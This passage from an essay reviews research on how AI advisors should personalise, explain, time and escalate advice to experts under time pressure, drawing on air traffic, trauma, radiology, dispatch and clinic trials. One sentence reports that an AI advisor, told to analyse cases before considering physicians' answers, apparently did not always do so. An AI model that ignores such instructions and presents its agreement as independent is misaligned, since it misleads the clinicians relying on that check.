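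- a group model of how the controllers solved them on average;
- an optimised model, which ignored the controllers and learned to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detours.

The researchers also varied how much explanation controllers received. Controllers saw the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or the heading and diagram with a sentence that included how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller went through all nine combinations on two conflicts.

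| Trial | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, over optimised |

The distance each model kept between aircraft helps explain the mixed results. The optimised advice aimed for about seven nautical miles and came early in Italy, but aimed for more than ten and came late in Sweden. A good part of a controller's "style" here was the distance they liked to leave, and those whose habits were close to the optimised advice generally responded better to it. In the second Swedish conflict, when controllers got the full explanation, those with similar habits changed the planned distance by a median of 1.1 miles and the others by 3.2.

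More explanation did not increase acceptance overall, and the data weakly suggested a decrease. Westin and colleagues reason that once controllers could see the intended distance, they could also see that it was not the one they wanted. This is a reason to keep the explanation, because one that raised acceptance of all advice would also raise acceptance of bad advice.

The personal models were weaker than the name suggests. Each controller had solved only 36 practice conflicts, six of each kind, which was too few to train a machine-learning model, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns they found in each controller's solutions. An emergency service would find it even harder to build such models, because its commanders never face the same fire repeatedly.

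### When the advice should differ

An advisor that always proposes what the expert would have done anyway can have a perfect acceptance rate without improving accuracy, because advice can improve accuracy only when the two disagree. A conformal advisor, which proposes the expert's usual choice, could still save effort or catch a lapse when a tired expert departs from habit. It could also make an expert more confident in a mistake they make every time.

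Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the MAHALO results into 20 guidelines. They recommend that a system look for the best solution first, then adjust it to the individual where appropriate, and that it be able to explain why its solution is better if it goes against the controller's preference. They also conclude that a system needs no explanation as long as it is "doing the right thing". But in these trials, "the right thing" was measured largely by the controller's own preference. A controller who sees familiar advice without a reason has no way to notice when the familiar answer is wrong.

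Some rules for mixing the two follow from this evidence, though researchers have yet to test them as a set.

1. Match the expert wherever the choice makes no difference to the result. If turning either aircraft works equally well, propose turning the one this controller usually turns.
2. Differ when the expert's usual solution would break a safety limit, or when another solution is better by more than a margin that experts in the job have agreed beforehand. Checking an unfamiliar proposal takes a second or so longer, and each one the expert rejects costs more, so tiny improvements are not worth an interruption.
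3. Put the usual solution next to the different one and mark only what changes. "Usual: B behind A, 4 miles. Here: B in front, 8 miles" is quicker to check than two full descriptions.
4. Let the expert adjust the advice. MAHALO's controllers could alter the heading before they accepted it, and they often did. Cocchioni and colleagues think this freedom is worth the slight loss when someone makes an optimal solution a little worse.
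5. Let experts set a preference directly when it comes down to a number. Westin and colleagues suggest the distance between aircraft as the first candidate. This also avoids the need for hundreds of past decisions by each person.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose that a new system start by closely matching the controller's own solutions and differ more as the controller comes to trust it. They point out that controllers need to use a system before they will trust it, but may be unwilling to use it without that trust. The proposal would probably raise acceptance, but Westin acknowledges in his thesis that matching can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs. After a month of advice that matched their own solutions, controllers would know nothing about the quality of the system's independent ones. A fairer way to earn trust is to keep a separate record of the cases in which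 the advice differed and show how those turned out.

Matching advice to the individual also has drawbacks for teams. Controllers hand over traffic to one another, and each needs to understand what the last one was doing. Westin notes that on an airliner's flight deck, uniform methods may be better than advice tailored to each pilot.

### Reasons an expert can check at a glance

A recommendation that differs from the expert's own choice needs a reason, but the usual kinds of reason are hard to use quickly. Many AI systems explain their output with feature weights, which show how much each input contributed to it. A route planner might list "precipitation 0.46, turbulence 0.31", but a pilot cannot check those numbers by looking out of the window.

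Zhang tested explanations of this type on lay people. In the experiment on guessing professions from biographies, some participants saw only the AI's answer and others also saw which words had influenced it. Zhang measured each biography's difficulty by how much the participants disagreed about it. On easy biographies, the highlighted words reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the explanations tended to increase overreliance. A second experiment used brain recordings to measure mental effort in 34 people recognising images. Explanations had no significant effect there, and people again relied on the AI less appropriately when the task was hard.

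This is probably because people need some idea of the answer to judge whether a reason is good. Experts in a familiar situation have that idea, so they may get more from explanations than Zhang's participants did. In an unfamiliar situation they are more like those lay participants, and a plausible reason may persuade them even if it is a bad one. Zhang also cites work in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice easier to check. This suggests giving reasons as cues the expert can look at directly, such as "two severe storms, one on each side of the route".

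People also stop reading the reasons. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people guessed the professions of the people in 50 biographies, some in one sitting and some in ten short sessions. Both groups decided faster and overrelied on the AI more as they went on. An expert may see hundreds of recommendations in a year, so a reason has to be short enough that the expert still takes it in the hundredth time.

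An advisor could also explain a recommendation by citing a similar past case. An expert's repertoire consists of situations and what happened in them, so "like the warehouse fire in March, but with people inside" may convey more than a list of factors. It gives an action, a result and an expectation in a few words. Some AI systems already explain themselves by showing similar examples from their training data. Zhang's two experiments tested only feature-based explanations, so they don't show whether a past case works better for an expert in a hurry. One vivid case could anchor the expert on the wrong type of situation, so a system that shows a case should also show the most important way the present one differs.

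Whether to show a confidence percentage is a harder question. According to Zhang's review, telling people how uncertain a model is has repeatedly helped them decide when to rely on it. But AI can be wrong with high confidence. The flight-planning computer would have been, because it did not account for the chance that the forecast was wrong. An overall accuracy figure also hides poor performance on unusual cases. Suppose a system is right in 95% of 900 routine cases and 60% of 100 unusual ones. It is right 91.5% of the time overall, and an expert who sees "92%" during an unusual case will trust it too much. It is more useful to show the system's record on cases like the present one, along with any assumption that would invalidate the advice if false.

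How much to show depends on the time available. Cocchioni and colleagues say that controllers in a time-critical situation generally want any workable solution, without having to dig through layers of information. For them, the distance at which the aircraft will pass is enough. Simkute's *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024) offers a framework for matching the features of an explanation to the way experts decide, according to their level of expertise, the risk and the time pressure. She developed it from research literature and workshops with interface designers, and illustrated it with imagined scenarios in journalism. The framework is a reasonable checklist, but not evidence that a particular explanation works at a particular speed.

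### One recommendation in two forms

The computer's poor route from Cheyenne to San Antonio shows the effect presentation can have even when the advice is bad. Both columns below present the same recommendation, an eastern route. The weather comes from the experiment, but the wording, scores and track record are invented.

| Part | Poor form | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Route E-1 (rank 1 of 6) | Go east of the main storms |
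| Reason | Precipitation 0.46, turbulence 0.31, distance 0.23 | No rain or turbulence forecast on this route |
| What to check | Nothing | Passes between two severe storms. Safe only if they stay apart, as forecast |
| Sign that it is failing | Nothing | The gap between them narrows |
| Alternative | Routes 2 to 6, with scores | West: moderate turbulence near the end, up to 29,000 feet. Fly higher to avoid it |
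| Confidence | 94% | Good route on 31 of 50 past days with scattered storms |

A pilot can read the first column in a few seconds but learns only that the computer rates its advice as highly reliable. The second takes longer to read, but it explains the weak point of the advice in terms that any airline pilot would recognise. It also answers the objection that led several pilots to give up the western route: the aircraft could climb to 33,000 feet. Some pilots would probably still go east, and only a trial could show how many.

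The better form suits a pilot who has several minutes, but a controller with 15 seconds needs the same idea cut down to an action and one number to check, such as "Turn B right, behind A. Passes at 7 miles."

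## Timing advice around the expert's first answer

Even advice as short as "Turn B right, behind A" can come at the wrong time. If it comes before the expert has read the situation, the expert may look for signs that fit the advice and never form an independent answer to check it against. If it comes later, the expert may already have acted, or may dismiss it because it contradicts a settled judgment. Experts who decide by recognition often have a first answer within seconds, which leaves little time between too early and too late.

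### A trauma experiment with timed cases

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested advice on experts who were short of time. The 35 participants came from six US health systems and were mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, many still in training. Each worked through 12 online cases of injured children, all borderline cases that the researchers chose from real records. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report, the vital signs and the examination findings in about 90 seconds. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

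In three cases the clinicians had no support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display added a recommendation on each of the two decisions once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made 75% of its recommendations correct. They analysed 816 decisions from 34 people, after dropping one participant whose videos failed.

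| Support | Accuracy of answers settled during the recording | Accuracy of answers settled afterwards | Odds ratio against no support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% | |
| Information | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |

Information with recommendations significantly improved decisions (odds ratio 1.80). For a clinician who is right 55% of the time, that means being right about 69% of the time. The smaller improvement with information alone could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of support could also be due to chance (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96–2.14), so the experiment does not show that adding recommendations to a display is better than the display alone. Neither kind of support changed how long people took.

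### How much of the gain came from the recommendations

In about half of the decisions, clinicians gave a first answer after hearing the vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. The recommendations came later still. The table below shows what happened in the 408 decisions for which the researchers had prepared a recommendation.

| What the clinician did | Recommendation right (306) | Recommendation wrong (102) |
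|---|---|---|
| Moved to the next case before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Kept a right answer | 88 | 29 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 51 | 26 |
| Switched to the right answer | 15 | 1 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 15 | 2 |
| First answered after seeing it, correctly | 29 | 6 |
| First answered after seeing it, wrongly | Not reported | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |

In a third of the decisions, the clinician never saw the recommendation. That share partly reflects the online format, which let people close a case early. In a real trauma room, the patient is still there after the decision, and the doctor can cancel an order for blood.

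When clinicians saw correct advice, they switched 15 answers to right and 15 to wrong, so switching produced no net gain. The 15 switches to wrong are odd, because only two people switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The counts for correct advice also add up to 303, not 306. The paper may have swapped two categories, in which case three people switched to a wrong answer and 15 gave a wrong first answer after the advice appeared.

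Either way, the recommendations explain only part of the gain over no support, which was at least eight percentage points. Suppose that clinicians who first answered after seeing the advice would otherwise have been right 55% of the time. Switches and late first answers together then add about ten correct decisions out of 408 (2.5 points) with the counts as printed, or about 15 (just under four points) with the two categories swapped. That leaves at least half of the gain unexplained, although the counts cannot show whether a recommendation stopped anyone from abandoning a right answer.

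Most of the remaining difference appeared before the recommendations did. Clinicians who settled on an answer during the recording were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the display was the same in both up to that point. Seeing the recommendations cannot explain this gap, because these clinicians had already settled on their answers. The gap may be due to chance or a difference between the cases, or clinicians may have been more careful when they expected their answers to be checked against a recommendation.

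The researchers suggest that recommendations made people reconsider. One emergency physician wrote that disagreement "forces me to stop and think", even when the AI was wrong. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. In the sepsis trial by Sivaraman and colleagues, seven of the 158 physicians who left comments likewise wrote that the advice had made them think harder. Some experts do reconsider, but neither study shows that reconsidering produced the improvement.

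### Time pressure strengthens whatever came first

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information and adjust too little afterwards. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe it with a formula. With no prior leaning either way, a simplified version is:

odds for an answer = (odds from what the person sees) × (odds from the advice)^β

A person who weighs the advice correctly has β = 1, and one anchored on it has a higher β. Suppose a fire commander's own cues favour pulling the crew out by 5 to 1, and an advisor that is right 80% of the time recommends staying. The advice favours staying by 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 5 to 4 for pulling out, and the commander should still do so. If β is 1.5, the commander treats the advice as favouring staying by 8 to 1, which makes the combined odds 8 to 5 for staying, and keeps the crew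 in.

Some of the increase in reliance on advice under time pressure may also be sensible, because people have had less time to find cues themselves. A commander who has had time to find only enough cues for odds of 3 to 1 should follow the same advice, even with no bias.

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 lay people to predict whether students would pass a course, giving them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. The AI's prediction appeared with each case. When the researchers had deliberately reversed a correct prediction, people rejected the wrong advice in 48% of cases with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds.

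A follow-up with 479 people gave them more time on cases where the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly raise overall accuracy. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds to decide were right 62% of the time if they worked alone and 38% if they saw the AI's answer. Telling those who saw the answer that the AI was unsure raised their accuracy to 44%. Extra time therefore undid little of the harm from seeing a wrong answer first.

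When people answer first, time pressure has the opposite effect on their use of advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time for forming a first answer from the time for weighing the AI's suggestion, using spatial reasoning and counting tasks. People mostly kept their first answers, but followed the AI more when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of shortening the time for a first answer depended on the task. Together with Rastogi's result, this suggests that hurried people stick with whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's.

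Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). In their second experiment, 316 lay people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation with each puzzle, and others had to answer before seeing it. Half the participants worked against on-screen timers. In the table, a score of 100% means choosing the best medicine every time, and overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

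| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no advice | 51% | 44 | |
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

With timers, answering first reduced overreliance but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and scores hardly differed. In 20 minutes, people who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles, and people who answered first about 22. Showing the advice first therefore looks better when there is a queue of cases, unless wrong advice does much more harm than right advice does good. For a single decision that has to be right, the extra 14 seconds may be worthwhile if there is time.

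The best order may also depend on the person. The researchers split participants in half according to how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised scores from 55% to 70% for the half that followed poor advice more often. The other half scored about the same in either order but were faster when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but participants' overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their overreliance in the next ten, so an advisor might be able to adapt its timing to each user.

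Showing a clock may itself do harm. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 lay people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then see advice and answer again. In some rounds, they earned a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. In those rounds, people who received an explanation with the advice accepted less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice. They finished in about 20 seconds, so they were rushing even though they had time left. The participants lacked the store of patterns that lets an expert reach a good answer quickly.

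### What happens with professionals

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's findings with the image, and the other recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, seeing its findings first helped only marginally, because the radiologists who did so also accepted more of its errors.

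Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not take these radiologists any longer, though they had no time limit. An expert who reads the image anyway does most of the thinking needed for a first answer, whether the advice comes before or after it. Swaroop's participants, however, could skip much of a puzzle by copying the AI.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult an AI either at the start of a written case or after answering it themselves. Overall scores did not differ significantly, at 85% with the AI first and 82% with it second. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They took 631 seconds per case and the others took 688, so the study did not test either order at emergency speed.

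In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not always done so. An advisor's agreement is weak confirmation if it has already seen the expert's answer, so the system should produce its own answer before it receives the expert's.

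In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied time pressure by having 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of consultations the experts replaced a previously correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The AI's figure had almost as much influence on the final estimates as the expert's own earlier one, and more influence under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

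The two-week gap weakens that 7% figure, because an expert can estimate the same image differently the second time even without an AI. None of the four studies with professionals varied the order of advice under time pressure, so nobody has yet run Swaroop's comparison on experts.

### Making people commit first

Requiring a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they accept an easy answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Its examples include checklists, pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

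*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The participants, who were lay people, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The results did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the table combines them.

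| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy did not change, which implies that people accepted somewhat less of the correct advice.

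Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the advice was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. Fogliato's radiologists likewise rated the AI less useful when they had to answer first. Emergency crews can stop looking at a system they dislike.

Experts who decide by recognition usually have a first answer already, so it may be enough for a system to infer it from something they do anyway, such as ordering blood or sending a crew inside. Asking them to fill in a form would add a task and might push them to settle on an answer sooner.

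### Four schedules for advice

These findings suggest four schedules, which a designer can combine. The times are estimates for advice of one line.

| Schedule | Time it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous situation display | A glance of a second or two at a time | Highlighting can steer the first answer |
| Advice on request | None unless the expert asks, then about 5 to 15 seconds | Experts who are confidently wrong do not ask |
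| Advice after a first answer | A few seconds to register the answer, then about 5 to 15 to weigh the advice | Experts may dismiss it or have acted already |
| Advice only on disagreement | None when the two agree, about 5 to 15 seconds otherwise | The system must know the expert's answer, and silence can look like approval |

A continuous display is suited to the period while the expert is still forming an answer. The trauma clinicians used theirs to keep track of findings and check their reasoning, and most regarded it as objective, which makes its errors harder to notice. The researchers suggest also showing which information is missing, how long it would take to get, and how likely it is to change the decision, so that a doctor could judge whether to wait for a scan.

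Advice that experts have to request doesn't interrupt them, but they may not use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI system in Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run in the background and check their work at set points. The new version was meant to be a safety net that didn't add to their mental load.

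Showing advice after the expert's first answer lets the expert think independently, but reading it takes time even when the advisor agrees. Showing advice only when the advisor disagrees avoids that delay. If expert and advisor are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on a yes-or-no question in 25.5% of cases, so the advisor would stay silent in nearly three quarters. That silence doesn't prove the expert right, since both may be wrong or the system may have stopped working. A small sign that the system has checked the case would rule out a system failure of that kind.

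### A 90-second decision

The latest useful moment for advice depends on how long the expert needs to use it:

latest moment = deadline − time to carry out the decision − time to weigh the advice

In this invented example, a trauma team must order blood for an injured child within 90 seconds of arrival. Giving the order takes 10 seconds and weighing a line of advice takes 15, so the advice must appear by 65 seconds. The timeline below combines the continuous display with advice on disagreement.

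| Seconds | What the team does | What the advisor shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Hears the ambulance crew's report | The reported findings, with no recommendation |
| 20–30 | Measures the vital signs | The pulse, rising since the ambulance, and a note that nobody has examined the abdomen |
| 30 | The lead doctor says "no blood for now", and a nurse records it | No recommendation, because the examination could change it |
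| 30–55 | Examines the child and finds a swollen abdomen | The new finding, beside the pulse |
| 55 | Continues treatment | "Consider blood. Pulse 120 to 150, abdomen swollen" |
| 55–70 | The doctor checks both signs and decides | The same line |
| 70–80 | Orders blood, or confirms the first answer | Nothing new |
| 80–90 | Has ten seconds to spare | Nothing new |

Waiting until 55 seconds gives the advisor the same examination findings as the doctor. A recommendation at 30 seconds would have left more time but would have been based on the pulse alone. If the doctor had ordered blood at 30 seconds and the advisor had agreed, it would not have shown a recommendation.

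If the doctor has not answered by 65 seconds, the advisor should show its recommendation anyway. The doctor is probably unsure, and waiting longer would make the advice useless. After that, it should hold back new recommendations, apart from warnings of immediate danger. It can make an exception if the team can easily reverse the decision, for example by cancelling the order before the blood arrives.

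The same calculation rules out late advice for many faster decisions. If an expert has 30 seconds in total and needs the same time to weigh the advice and act, the advice would have to appear within five seconds, before most experts could have read the situation. The fireground commanders estimated that they made most of their decisions in under a minute. For the quickest of those, an advisor can show a display prepared beforehand or give advice on the way to the fire.

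## Designing warnings that experts notice and believe

A warning interrupts an expert who is already acting on a judgment of the situation, so it is justified only when that judgment may be wrong. Experts who decide by recognition reassess a situation when events do not go as they expected. A warning should prompt them to reassess when they have missed the mismatch or could not have perceived it.

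### Warnings that show a failed expectancy

An AI advisor could warn the officer in the house with the hidden basement fire by displaying "Evacuate" or "Floor hotter than a kitchen fire explains". "Evacuate" makes no sense to someone who believes he is fighting a small kitchen fire, and he may well conclude that the system is wrong. The second warning gives him a fact that contradicts his belief and suggests where to look. If only seconds remained, the system could add "Get out" to the same line. No experiment has compared these wordings.

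To produce such a warning, a system needs an idea of what the expert thinks is happening, which it might infer from an order to take a hose to the kitchen. It also needs a prediction of what should happen if the expert is right, and a measurement to compare with it. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) reviewed more than 1,000 incident accounts from earlier interviews and added eight new interviews with wildfire commanders and surgeons. They concluded that people detect trouble mainly by comparing events with what they expected, and that they often need expertise to notice anything odd.

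In one of their cases, a trainee nurse saw that a newborn's temperature was low and turned up the heat in the incubator. The temperature fell over four readings in a row. An experienced nurse walked past, noticed the baby's mottled skin, and fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics for a suspected infection. An alarm reading "temperature low" would only have repeated what the trainee already knew and had acted on, whereas "temperature still falling after extra heat" would have shown her that her explanation for the low temperature had failed.

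Experts sometimes set deadlines for what they expect to happen. A wildland firefighter told interviewers that when progress was slower than expected, he set "an egg timer in my mind" and withdrew if conditions kept getting worse. A surgeon gave himself five more minutes to identify a duct before switching to open surgery. People under pressure lose track of time, so an AI advisor could monitor these deadlines for them.

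This kind of warning cannot cover every danger. In 2013, firefighters in West, Texas, fought a fire at a fertiliser depot as they would any building fire, and the ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, give inconsistent accounts of how much the crews knew about the chemical, but say that the cues mainly pointed to an ordinary structure fire. Nothing visible contradicted the crews' expectations until it was too late. For such hazards, the warning has to come from stored records, preferably while the crew is on the way to the fire: "Ammonium nitrate on site. Can explode in a fire."

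### Why experts explain warnings away

Researchers use "fixation" to mean holding on to a first interpretation too long. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described it in operators of nuclear plants and steel mills. The operators' first interpretation was usually right or plausible when they formed it, but as new evidence arrived, they found a reason to discount each piece. People who came in later, without that interpretation, often saw the problem at once.

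Klein and colleagues suggest that experts may be more prone to fixation than novices, because they know more ways to explain an odd sign. They also predict that a decisive piece of evidence will have less effect if the expert has already explained away several minor ones. Both ideas are hypotheses, since the team did not code or count its cases. If they are right, a system that sends each weak sign as a separate alert could make fixation worse by giving the expert practice at dismissing them. A better system would present signs that contradict the same reading in one alert: "Water has had no effect, room still heating, fire unusually quiet." Collecting signs delays the warning, so the system should send a single sign of serious danger immediately.

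Experts can also be right to explain away a reading. Another nurse in the same collection saw a pale, shaking newborn whose test strips showed acceptable blood sugar. She decided that the strips or her technique was at fault and asked the laboratory for a test, which gave a dangerously low result of 25. A system that relied on the strips would not have warned her, and one that pressed her to accept their reading would have done harm.

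Stress makes unusual signs harder to notice. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians, who described getting tunnel vision on difficult calls, concentrating on the critical treatment and missing other information. Nine said in some form that under stress people fall back to the level of their training. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, which used a simulated cardiac case, high stress left paramedics' well-rehearsed checklist actions intact but worsened their communication, recall and overall performance.

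These accounts come from memory, and 12 of the 25 clinicians had only basic certification and averaged under two and a half years' experience. More experienced clinicians may do better. Still, the findings suggest linking a warning to an action the crew has drilled, because drilled actions hold up under stress. They also suggest sending it to whoever has attention to spare. Often one crew member treats the patient while the other talks to the family, and the one talking to the family may be more likely to notice a message.

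### How many warnings are true

Even an accurate system produces mostly false warnings when the event is rare. Suppose an event happens in 1% of cases, and a system detects 90% of events but also flags 5% of the cases without one. In 10,000 cases there are 100 events, and the system catches 90. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, about 15%, are true. The general formula is:

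share of warnings that are true = (event rate × detection rate) / [(event rate × detection rate) + (1 − event rate) × false positive rate]

With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer false warnings but misses more events. The table shows this trade-off for the same system over 10,000 cases, assuming its risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for cases with and without the event.

| False positive rate | Events caught | Events missed | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
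|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 10 | 81% |

Designers can avoid this trade-off only by improving the system or using it where the event is more common. If the event happened in 10% of cases, with the same detection and false positive rates, two thirds of the warnings would be true.

Experts are often right to dismiss such warnings. A flag from the system with the 5% false positive rate multiplies the odds of an event by 18. If an expert's own examination has reduced the chance to one in 1,000, the warning raises it only to about 2%. This calculation assumes the warning is independent evidence, and the result changes if the warning contains a fact the expert has not seen.

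When most warnings are false, people stop responding to the true ones too, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on remote patient monitoring, summarises research that links high alarm volumes to more overrides, slower responses and less trust. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false alert rates of 86–99% for clinical monitoring systems and override rates of 49–96% for drug safety alerts. A low share of true warnings is acceptable only if checking one takes little effort and missing an event would be very harmful.

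### Alerts during emergency calls

Emergency dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of a model that analysed calls and updated its estimate of the likelihood of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen in half of the calls and suppressed it in the other half. Dispatchers could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

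The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 0.7% were arrests. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, and dispatchers detected 77.5%. Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, close to the 15% in the calculation above, whereas dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected an arrest.

The researchers analysed 654 cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when they could see the alert and 90.5% when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert came about 20 seconds earlier.

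The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so perfect use of the alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. The speed result is harder to explain this way, because the alert gave dispatchers a chance to recognise arrests sooner and they did not use it.

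Following every alert would have caught the 54 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, but it would also have required 1,519 more urgent ambulance dispatches, 2.7% above the usual number. That is about 28 dispatches for each extra arrest recognised, which an emergency service might well consider worthwhile. But individual dispatchers saw alerts that were wrong four times out of five and, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes, gave no reasons.

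The researchers regretted not training the dispatchers more and called for fewer false alerts. Dispatchers who believed an alert had to send a full cardiac arrest response, which may have been another problem. If the alert had read "Possible cardiac arrest. Ask again about breathing," a false alarm would have added only one question to the call, but nobody tested that version. Speech models have improved greatly since 2019, but cardiac arrests are still rare among calls, so even a better model would need a very low false positive rate.

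### A clinic assistant that interrupts by severity

Penda Health rebuilt its assistant to check clinicians' work in the background. The assistant sorts its feedback into three levels. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red result is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change anything.

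*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who read the notes from a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

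The pop-up alone did not change what clinicians did. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both for clinicians who saw the warnings and for a comparison group whose warnings were recorded but not shown. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. That share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others.

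The physicians' ratings also provide a check on whether the colours were related to errors. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the tool's final colour for that part.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
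| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours tracked errors in three of the four parts. They were uninformative for the choice of tests, so there was little reason to interrupt anyone with a red warning there. Even when the colour for treatment was green, there was a one in three chance of an error by the physicians' standards, so clinicians should not treat green as approval.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 Penda clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55–1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Clinicians with the tool wrote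 better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

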